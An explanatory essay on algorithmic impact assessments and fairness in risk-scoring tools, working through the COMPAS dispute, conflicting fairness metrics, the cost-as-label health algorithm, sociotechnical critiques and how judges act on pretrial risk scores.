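# Algorithmic impact assessments and the case for judging AI systems where they are used

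## Fairness measures, automated decisions and impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured examination of how an automated system is likely to affect people. The organisation that builds or uses the system writes the assessment before the system goes into use and updates it later. The AI Now Institute, a research group, recommended such assessments in the late 2010s, and the Canadian government took up the idea, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020), a British guide to ways of checking algorithms.

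The systems discussed here score people, such as defendants awaiting trial or job applicants. Computer scientists usually check such a system for unfairness with a fairness metric, a formula that compares a model's outputs or errors across groups of people. Advocates of judging these systems where they are used argue that a model can satisfy a fairness metric and still produce unfair results, because the results also depend on what an institution does with the score. The metrics also conflict with one another, which became public knowledge in 2016 through a dispute over a tool used in American courts.

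### From records to a decision

A scoring model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person into a number. Its developers collect past cases, find which facts were associated with some outcome, and weight each fact accordingly. The recorded outcome that the model learns to predict is called its label.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a simple example. American judges consult it when deciding what happens to a person between arrest and trial. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, researchers developed it by analysing about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions to find what best predicted a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings.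 Each factor carries points according to how strongly it is associated with the outcome, and the points can be added up without a computer. Four factors count towards the score for missing court and seven towards the score for a new arrest, and a table converts each total to a number from 1 to 6. The prediction of violence is a flag that is either present or absent.

The label here is arrest, so a high score predicts arrest. That is close to what a judge cares about but not the same, because police miss some people who commit crimes and arrest some who haven't.

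The PSA recommends neither release nor detention. Local officials first write a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release, and the judge then decides after considering the evidence and hearing the lawyers. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) advises that the matrix should never include detention or financial conditions, but the calculation of the score does not enforce this. Two neighbouring counties could use the same model and attach quite different consequences to a score of 5.

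### Four measures from one table

The tool in the 2016 quarrel was COMPAS, which Northpointe sold to courts. Northpointe was the developer (the party that builds a system), and Broward County, Florida, was a deployer (the party that uses a system on people). Most defendants booked into the county's jail answered a questionnaire, and the software converted their answers into scores from 1 to 10. It labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

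Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained two years of these scores and searched court records for new arrests in the two years after each person's score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts medium and high scores together as "higher risk" and reports these outcomes:

| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
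| Black defendants, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White defendants, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. Here it is 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had rated higher risk. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had rated low risk. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

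The *positive predictive value* is the share of higher-risk ratings that turned out right. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with such a rating, 1,369 (63%) were arrested again. Of the 854 white defendants with one, 505 (59%) were.

The same 805 people count as errors in two of these measures, which differ only in the denominator. The 805 are 45% of the Black defendants with no new arrest and 37% of the Black defendants rated higher risk. The two measures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them in a later article, which described the 45% and 23% as shares of the defendants rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, the ratings were wrong slightly more often for white defendants (41%) than for Black defendants (37%).

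### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica objected to the error rates. In its original May 2016 article, it reported that the formula it examined wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe answered that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, meaning that its positive predictive value was similar. The company called the gap in error rates a natural consequence of applying unbiased scoring rules to groups whose scores are distributed differently.

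Both sides had correct figures and largely agreed on them. In its reply, ProPublica accepted that a group with more new arrests would be expected to get more higher-risk ratings, but thought this left out the view of a defendant wrongly marked as a future offender. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the newsroom that the score might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and still biased from the perspective of the defendant, because a judge wants to know how far to trust a rating, while a defendant who will not offend again wants to know the chance of being rated higher-risk.

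Critics also questioned how ProPublica handled the data. Some thought it had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low, but the statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same records to show that the gap in error rates also appears at a stricter cut-off. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a processing error that had inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and predictive values in the table above are therefore unreliable for Broward County. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's central finding.

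### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that no better engineering could have satisfied both sides. The four measures are tied together by an identity, in which *p* is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, Np will have the outcome. The tool correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) of them, or Np(1 − FNR) people. A share PPV of all flags is correct and the rest are false, so the number of false flags is Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the N(1 − p) people who will not have the outcome gives the false positive rate, and N cancels.

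Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. It has a PPV of 0.60 in both, so it works equally well for them in Northpointe's sense, and it also misses the same share of future arrests in both, with an FNR of 0.35. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 0.5 and 0.3.

- At a base rate of 0.5, 500 people will have a new arrest. The tool flags 325 of them correctly and about 217 other people falsely. Those 217 come from the 500 people who will have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is about 43%.
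- At a base rate of 0.3, 300 people will have a new arrest. The tool flags 195 of them correctly and 130 other people falsely. Those 130 come from 700 people, so the false positive rate is about 19%.

The tool's ratings are equally trustworthy in both groups, but a person who will stay out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get a bad rating if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

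Equalizing the false positive rates creates a difference in another measure. If PPV stays at 0.60 and the false positive rate in the high-base-rate group is cut to 19%, the tool must miss about 72% of the future arrests in that group, against 35% in the other. If instead both groups have a false positive rate of 43% and a false negative rate of 35%, a higher-risk rating would be right 60% of the time in one group and only 39% of the time in the other. A judge who treated the two ratings alike would then be making a mistake.

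A similar conflict arises when a model gives people probabilities instead of sorting them into two categories. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set three fairness conditions for such scores. The first is calibration: among the people in each group to whom the model gives a 30% chance, about 30% should have the outcome. The second is that people who will have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who will not have it should also get the same average score in both groups. They proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximate versions of the conditions require a situation close to one of those two exceptions. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so human judges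 estimating risk would face the same limit, though human judgement may have other merits.

### Who chooses the measure

When base rates differ, then, someone must choose which measure to equalise, and the mathematics does not choose.

There is a decent argument for putting calibration first. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score means different things in different groups, whoever relies on it has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group, which is what most people want a fair tool to prevent. They call calibration clearly crucial for a risk tool, but allow that it may still be important to know that a tool violates the other two conditions. This argument depends on how a decision-maker will respond to the score, so it is about how the tool is used.

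Other arguments favour different fairness measures, and they also depend on how a system is used. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, compare a résumé screen with a criminal court. An employer who wrongly lets a weak candidate through loses an hour to an interview, whereas a wrongly rejected candidate is out of the running, so false negatives matter more. In a criminal court a false positive can keep someone locked up, and there they think one might care most about equalising false positives. Chouldechova adds a case in which a high score can benefit the person scored. The American federal courts use a risk score partly to direct help towards people under supervision, and a false positive there means someone gets support they did not need.

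The base rate, *p*, is also less certain than the formula suggests. In these data it measures arrests, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who offends. Canadian researchers quoted by ProPublica, who published a 2013 study of another risk score, raised the possibility that bias within the justice system distorts the measurement of "true" recidivism. If so, a tool can be perfectly calibrated to a skewed record, and none of the measures above would reveal the problem, because they are all calculated as if the label were correct.

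### Impact assessments, bias audits and data protection assessments

Policymakers use several names for the checks they want on such systems, often loosely.

A *bias audit* tests a system's outputs for differences between groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes it as a narrow test of one specific hypothesis, and warns that a system which treats men and women alike may still discriminate in other ways or have other effects on society. New York City requires a bias audit from employers who use automated hiring tools. In an example in the Rules of the City of New York, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, and the auditor reports the ratio of the two rates, 0.979. That ratio does not measure who would have done the job well, so neither ProPublica's measure nor Northpointe's can be calculated from it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision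 Tools* (2023) confirms that the law does not require any particular action in response to the result.

A *data protection impact assessment* starts from personal data. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires one before any processing of such data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people whose data it holds, and set out its safeguards. (The regulation may change: member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments to it in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.)

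An *algorithmic impact assessment*, which developed from the environmental impact assessment, starts from the system and its effects on people, whether or not the problem lies in the data. In May 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published guidance on the subject, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO, 2025). Under this standard, an assessment examines the effects of an AI system and its foreseeable applications on individuals, groups and society at large. The standard's headings cover the data and the model, but also the environment in which the system will run, the people it directly affects, its benefits and harms, and how others might misuse it. A bias audit can supply some, but not most, of the evidence for such an assessment.

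The PSA shows why the way a tool is used might matter as well as its error rates. Imagine two counties where the tool has identical error rates. One responds to a score of 5 with a reminder before each hearing, the other with weekly reporting and an ankle monitor. A wrong score of 5 does almost no harm in the first county and considerable harm in the second, yet both counties get the same result on every metric in this section. Chouldechova points out that an instrument can be fair by a given criterion and still do disproportionate harm to one group "depending on how and where it is used". Selbst and colleagues go further and argue that fairness is a property of the whole legal or social system in which the tool sits. If they are even roughly right, an assessor has to examine more than the model.

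## The argument that fairness belongs to whole systems

Selbst and colleagues wrote for computer scientists who try to build fairer models, a field they belong to themselves. They call most of the field's individual papers excellent on their own terms, but object that nearly all of them define fairness for a model and leave out the court or company that will use it. Computer scientists call this abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Large software could hardly be built without it, but Selbst and colleagues think it goes wrong when applied to fairness.

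### The category error

Their argument has four steps:

1. A model turns data about a person into an output, such as a risk score.
2. Fairness concerns what happens to people. After a first court hearing a defendant goes home on a promise to return, goes home on bail or stays in jail, and these are the outcomes by which people judge whether the court was just.
3. The model does not produce those outcomes. The court does, through its judges and rules as well as its software.
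4. Fairness is therefore a property of the court, or of an employer's whole hiring process, and the model is one part of it.

If this is right, anyone who calls a model fair without considering where people use it makes a category error by applying the word to the wrong sort of thing. Selbst and colleagues compare such a person to a company that designs a mobile phone without knowing about data plans, satellites or regulators, and whose handset may have no defects and still be unable to make a call.

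The third step matters in practice when a vendor promises that racial disparities will stay below some level if a court uses certain cut-offs. Judges follow the scores only some of the time, so disparities in the courtroom may exceed that level even if the vendor's calculation was correct.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. When engineers call a brake safe, they mean that it will do its part to keep a car safe in ordinary use, and "fair model" could be similar shorthand. Selbst and colleagues leave some room for this reading, since they accept that a designer who keeps adding social context may eventually capture enough of it to make useful claims about fairness. Their argument seems to support a narrower conclusion than "category error" suggests, namely that we can infer little about outcomes from a model's fairness result until someone specifies how people will use the model. Even this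 narrower conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model once and sell it everywhere.

The computer scientist Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, defends the stronger version of this argument. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS's error rates. That would settle one dispute, but people would still disagree about whether the state may jail someone for a crime they have not committed, and about whether defendants can understand and challenge their scores.

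### Three frames and five traps

Selbst and colleagues distinguish three frames, each drawing a different boundary around what one examines. The Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor pretrial tool, can illustrate them.

In the *algorithmic frame*, the designer takes the data and the label as given and checks how well the model predicts the label from the data. For the pretrial tool, the designer would check how well the nine factors predict missed hearings and new arrests. This frame has no definition of fairness, because the designer aims only for a good fit.

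In the *data frame*, the designer also questions the inputs and outputs, asking whether arrest is a sensible label, whether the records reflect past bias, and whether error rates differ between groups. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame, as did both sides of the COMPAS dispute.

The *sociotechnical frame* also includes the judge, the release policy and the institutions around them. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules and institutions that make it work. An analyst using this frame would compare how many people in each group stay in jail, rather than how many get a score of 5.

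The paper then names five mistakes, or traps, that come from leaving out social context:

- **Framing trap:** the designer fails to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold, for instance by leaving out the judge.
- **Portability trap:** the designer reuses a tool in a new setting where the assumptions behind it may not hold.
- **Formalism trap:** the designer takes a mathematical formula for the full meaning of fairness.
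- **Ripple effect trap:** the designer overlooks how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people already in the system.
- **Solutionism trap:** the designer never considers that the best answer may involve no technology.

Selbst and colleagues suggest working through the list backwards, starting with whether to build anything. A designer who goes ahead should publish the findings of each check as limitations of the work.

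### What the 80% rule leaves out

Part of the formalism trap is the problem seen in COMPAS, that fairness metrics conflict and mathematics cannot determine which one to use. Selbst and colleagues go further and question whether any formula can validly describe fairness. They argue that fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable, and that a formula loses all of this.

The procedural point is the easiest to test, because American employment law contains a rule that looks like a formula. Under a guideline of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the acceptance rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020), included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, gives an example: if 25% of women receive job offers and that is the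 highest rate, at least 20% of men should receive them too. Computer scientists have turned this rule into a measure of bias called "disparate impact", after the legal doctrine it comes from.

In the doctrine itself, the 80% threshold is only the first of three stages. The employer can next show that its test was job-related and consistent with business necessity. The person suing can then show that the employer refused to use an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

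Suppose two employers each hire 25% of the men who apply and 18% of the women, a ratio of 0.72 in both cases. One employer tests whether applicants for a warehouse job can lift the boxes, and nobody has found an equally good test that more women pass. The other uses a personality quiz with no connection to the work. A court that goes through all three stages could still find for the first employer and against the second. New York City's hiring audits also report a ratio of selection rates and leave out the later stages.

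Selbst and colleagues use *contextual* to mean that people distinguish between one another all the time, and whether a distinction is wrong depends on a society's history and on the setting. Even American law, which they consider a poor yardstick because it often lags behind social science, has different rules for race and disability, for schools and employers, and for public and private bodies.

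They call fairness *contestable* because people argue about it and change their minds, and courts and legislatures change the law in response. A developer who writes one definition of fairness into code takes a side, often without telling anyone. Narayanan thinks this has happened in organ transplantation. Doctors and the public may care about which patients most deserve an organ as well as how many lives are saved. According to Narayanan, the shift to allocating organs by algorithm gave priority to measurable benefits such as lives saved, a large change in medical ethics that got little public debate.

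He also offers a deeper reason why such choices are hard to write down. In a 1959 paper on public administration, Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract. They find out how much they value speed against accuracy, for example, when they have to choose between actual policies. But a machine-learning model's goal has to be set before anyone has seen the policies it will lead to. If Lindblom was right, the people commissioning a model often cannot supply a considered goal that early, and the developers may choose whatever goal is technically convenient.

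These numbers can still be useful. The 80% rule remains in law because a large gap in hiring is a decent reason to look further. In their machine learning textbook, Narayanan and his co-authors similarly argue that fairness metrics in general can alert people to a discriminatory system, but that designers shouldn't treat them as constraints to satisfy.

### A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

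A metric can also mislead when the label is a poor stand-in for what people care about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, found a large-scale example of this in American health care.

Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The places are expensive, so they use an algorithm to choose the patients. The algorithm in this study took a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, and predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for enrolment and prompted a doctor to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

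The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the algorithm's inputs and the patients' medical records and later costs, a combination outsiders rarely get. This let them check whether patients with the same score went on to cost the same and whether they were equally sick.

Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same. At the median score, Black patients had average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and the costs were also close among the highest scorers. By the standard of calibration, the algorithm had little racial bias. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average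 and white patients 3.8.

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' need. Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to possible causes such as transport, demands from work and childcare, distrust of medicine and doctors' behaviour, but their data cannot separate these. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the kind of care also differed, with more of the spending on Black patients going towards emergencies, such as complications of diabetes.

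The researchers estimated the effect by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on three different labels. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

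| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group, to 26.7%, while the group's share of all costs fell by about four percentage points. The 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation sorted patients by their actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict.

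The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives the reduction as 86%. The two groups kept working together without payment, aiming to put an improved predictor into a later version. The 84% reduction was measured on stored data, and the paper does not report what happened to patients afterwards.

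Advocates of judging whole systems can find support in this study. The algorithm would have passed a calibration check against the recorded label, and only someone who knew how Americans get medical care would have suspected that cost was a poor measure of need. But the repair is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can't be fair or unfair. The researchers found the fault by examining the data and removed most of it by changing the label, both of which are work in the data frame. They did not change the unequal access to care that made cost a bad label.

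### When the best answer may be no model

A designer can fix a label only after someone has decided to build a model. Selbst and colleagues warn that people who start with a technology and work outwards never get to ask whether they should build it.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes two situations in which adding more context to a model won't help. One is an ongoing political dispute about what fairness requires, because a model needs a fixed definition. The other is a system too complex to model, perhaps because it depends on things nobody can measure, such as how local politics will change. In that case, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. The paper recommends studying the likely effects first when the stakes are high.

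For pretrial risk scores, designers would first ask whether a score suits the goal of jailing fewer people before trial. Selbst and colleagues want them to compare the proposed tool with the present human process and with policies that make the score unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for people charged with nonviolent crimes. They also suggest asking whether missing a court date is largely a sign of poverty. If it is, a county might do better to pay people's bus fare to court. When the law requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing, designers can only work through the remaining traps.

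Narayanan reports an unusual attempt to answer the opening question with numbers. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents regarded even short jail stays as a grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. Hypothetical survey choices are weak evidence, and other methods might give different answers. If the finding holds, though, it counts against detaining people based on a risk score, even if the tool's error rates are equal.

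A hiring tool may not work at all. Journalists tested Retorio, which scores job applicants from video, and found that the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A tool that scores people nearly at random could pass a bias audit easily, since random scores favour no group. Vendors of such tools advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance.

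Some humanities scholars call for "ethical refusal", which, according to *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), means asking whether people should build certain technologies at all. But refusal also has drawbacks. If a court stops using a risk score, its judges still have to guess who will return to court, and their guesses may be worse. The solutionism trap is a good reason to consider alternatives, but a designer who has considered them may reasonably decide to build.

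### Putting the context into the model

A computer scientist might accept most of this but reply that the formulas have so far been too narrow, and that formal models can include context if it matters.

Kusner and Loftus propose doing this with causal models. A causal model is a diagram in which each point is a variable and each arrow means that one variable influences another. In one of their examples, an applicant's country of origin influences their religion, and country of origin, religion and type of work all influence the chance of getting a visa. A researcher can use such a model to ask whether an algorithm would have decided differently if the same person had belonged to another religion. If the decision would always have been the same, the algorithm satisfies what Kusner and Loftus call counterfactual fairness.

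The same method can account for unmeasured factors, such as racism among jurors, by calculating how much the conclusions would change if those factors were strong. It can also trace the effects of a decision over time. For example, a scholarship may let a single parent work fewer hours, which raises their grades and then their chance of entering law school. Causal models can represent at least some of what Selbst and colleagues criticize the field for leaving out.

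Kusner and Loftus acknowledge that several diagrams can fit the same data equally well. The modeller therefore needs experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them, and a bad choice can make discrimination worse. They also see a warning sign when a trait such as ethnic origin influences nearly everything in the diagram, because they think an algorithm would then hide the problems of a system that needs fundamental change. Their formal approach leads them to a concern close to the solutionism trap.

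A complete causal model would also not settle the contestable part of fairness. Narayanan describes how Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016, based, it said, on cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a chosen area. Researchers could in principle trace this gap through segregation, income and shopping habits, but that would not tell them how much of it a delivery company ought to correct. Narayanan thinks that question belongs to democratic politics.

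The objection therefore succeeds against the framing trap, where the complaint is about missing parts, and does much less against the formalism trap.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to find

Another objection rests on comparing the model with the human judgement it replaces. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of discrimination may lie about why they preferred one candidate, or may not know. An investigator can't rerun the manager's decision with the candidate's sex changed, but can do this with an algorithm, and can also check which data the developers used and which outcome they built the software to predict.

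This lets the investigator divide a hiring gap among its possible causes. The developers may have chosen an outcome that disadvantages women or given the model poor inputs, or the training may have failed to make good use of them. The groups may also differ for reasons outside the decision, such as one group having attended worse schools. Lawyers need to know which of these causes explains the gap, because the law may treat each one differently.

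In the Obermeyer study, for example, the researchers could trace the bias to one choice, the use of cost as the label, because they had the inputs, the outputs and the stated objective. It would be much harder to trace bias to its source in thousands of separate judgements by doctors.

The argument made by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues depends on rules that require someone to keep the training data and the other components and to give investigators access to them. Without such rules, they write, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They also claim that better prediction can help disadvantaged groups. In their analysis of pretrial decisions in New York, where nine of every ten people in jail were Black or Hispanic, using an algorithm could in principle have reduced the number of people jailed by 42% with no increase in crime. This result assumes that courts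 would act on the predictions.

Selbst and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since a component that investigators can examine is still only one part of a system. The objection does weaken the case for refusing to build a model, because a court or employer that drops its model also loses a record that others could check. But some harms involve little or no difference between groups, so a better test for discrimination would miss them. Narayanan points to automated systems that wrongly accused people of welfare fraud and gave them no way to appeal. One of these systems led the Dutch government to resign. In his view, the people accused mainly lacked procedural protection.

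### Formal work and social change

Formal research on fairness can be useful even if no formula captures fairness. Abebe, Barocas, Kleinberg and others argued this in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). Narayanan quotes their observation that computing can "foreground long-standing social problems in a new way". ProPublica's two error rates did this for American courts. Narayanan adds that, in practice, bias is easier to measure in one central system than in many scattered human decisions. Abebe and colleagues also value technical work that shows what technical methods cannot do. The proofs that fairness metrics conflict are an example.

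Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several corrections, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. But he finds few such cases, and he thinks companies have used bias audits to distract from harder questions. He concedes that nobody has really tested whether small technical improvements delay deeper reform.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green tries to keep a role for algorithms without relying on formulas. He calls the usual approach "formal" because it examines one decision procedure in isolation. In his "substantive" approach, he starts with the social inequalities behind the data and asks whether a reform, with or without an algorithm, would reduce them. The conflict between metrics is then less of an obstacle, because reformers can change what surrounds the decision, for instance by replacing ankle monitors with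 reminders. But Green's approach requires agreement about which inequalities are unjust. That may be harder to get than agreement on a metric, and Narayanan notes that redistributive policies remain broadly unpopular in the United States.

### Where to stop

If an assessor must look beyond the model, it is unclear how far. Courts depend on police, police on city budgets, and budgets on elections. Selbst and colleagues admit that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They advise drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and stating clearly what it includes. This requirement is very weak, since a model and a single judge would satisfy it.

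de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, revise the critique at this point. They hold that no large organisation could function without abstraction, because each department has to work from a simplified picture of the others. The thing to look for is therefore a harmful omission. They define a "misabstraction" as a description that leaves out critical context and so causes problems when people put the resulting system to use. To help find such omissions, they divide the sociotechnical frame into three levels: the operational (the people using the tool), the organisational (management and complaints) and the institutional (laws and norms).

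They tried this on the documents with which the Dutch public employment service invited companies to build a system for matching jobseekers to work. They found an omission at every level, including the algorithmic one:

- **Algorithmic:** the documents set no minimum standard of performance and did not ask for results by group.
- **Operational:** caseworkers could send feedback on the matches, but nothing ensured that they could find out why the system had made them.
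- **Organisational:** jobseekers had no way to complain that was connected to the system.
- **Institutional:** the documents covered privacy law in detail and did not mention discrimination law.

This is easier to apply than advice to consider the context, and a public body could act on all four findings before signing a contract. But nobody had yet built the system, so the study could identify gaps in a specification but not actual harm. The agency may also have had a complaints office that the documents did not mention. The definition also has a weakness, because people can be sure an omission was critical only after something goes wrong.

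*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) describes another way to search. It uses known root causes of unfairness, such as bias in a system's requirements, to prompt thinking about what could go wrong. Both methods work best where earlier failures have shown what to look for. De Troya and colleagues knew to check for discrimination law because researchers had already documented discrimination by hiring tools. They leave the right degree of abstraction to future research, and an agency buying a new kind of system would have much less to guide it.

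## What happens when people act on a model's scores

Courts and public agencies have used risk scores long enough for researchers to compare a model's recommendations with what officials then did. Selbst and colleagues warned that a vendor's fairness guarantee could fail when officials act on the scores, especially if judges depart from them more often in certain types of case.

### From a recommendation to a decision

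Suppose a tool recommends detention before trial for 30% of the defendants in each of two groups. Judges then decide for themselves. In group A, they release 40% of the defendants whom the tool flagged and detain 10% of the rest. In group B, they release only 20% of the flagged defendants and detain 20% of the rest. For every 100 defendants in each group, this gives:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
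| Flagged by the tool | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged and detained | 18 | 24 |
| Not flagged but detained | 7 | 14 |
| Detained in total | 25 | 38 |

The recommendations are equal, but the court detains people in group B about one and a half times as often. Seven of the 13 points in the gap come from defendants the tool never flagged. A reviewer who looked only at releases against the tool's advice would miss more than half of the gap.

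The arithmetic has a general form. If the tool flags a share *s* of a group, and judges release a share *r* of those flagged and detain a share *d* of the rest, then:

detention rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)d

A vendor can make promises about *s*, but the court determines *r* and *d*. If *r* and *d* are the same for both groups, equal recommendation rates lead to equal detention rates. Any gap in the recommendations also shrinks, because the overrides multiply it by (1 − r − d). Suppose a tool flags 40% of one group and 20% of another, and judges override both groups at group A's rates. The detention rates are then 30% and 20%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 10. Human discretion can therefore widen or narrow a gap, and both have happened.

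### Unequal responses to the same advice

In Kentucky's bail system, a court officer interviewed each arrested person and added up points from 12 questions. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a pending case added seven points and the lack of a settled local address added two. The officer then phoned a judge, described the case and gave the risk level as low, moderate or high. The judge decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

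In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for anyone rated low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. The scoring did not change, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". Albright (2024) studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by about 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%.

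The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had fared about equally, though Albright has less than three months of data from that period.

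Most of this difference came from variation between judges. When Albright allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their habits less. For every 10 percentage point increase in the Black share of a judge's caseload, the response was about 4 points smaller. Kentucky's racial gap could therefore have widened even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike, and an audit of a single courtroom might have found nothing.

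Evidence from Virginia complicates the case for having judges simply follow the tool. Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no evidence that the scores for nonviolent offenders changed racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges gave them harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

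### Blame and mercy

Judges have their own reasons for following or ignoring a score. McKay writes that if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can find out whether a person held in jail would have stayed out of trouble. Albright thinks the Kentucky law changed judges' incentives, because a judge who followed the recommendation could leave some of the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature.

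That would explain why decisions changed when the risk information had not. But the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may not have done before. Albright estimates that judges were already consulting the levels in about 81% of cases, and correcting for this reduces the effect near the moderate–high cut-off only from 7.6 points to 6.2. The evidence about blame is more indirect, because court records don't include judges' motives.

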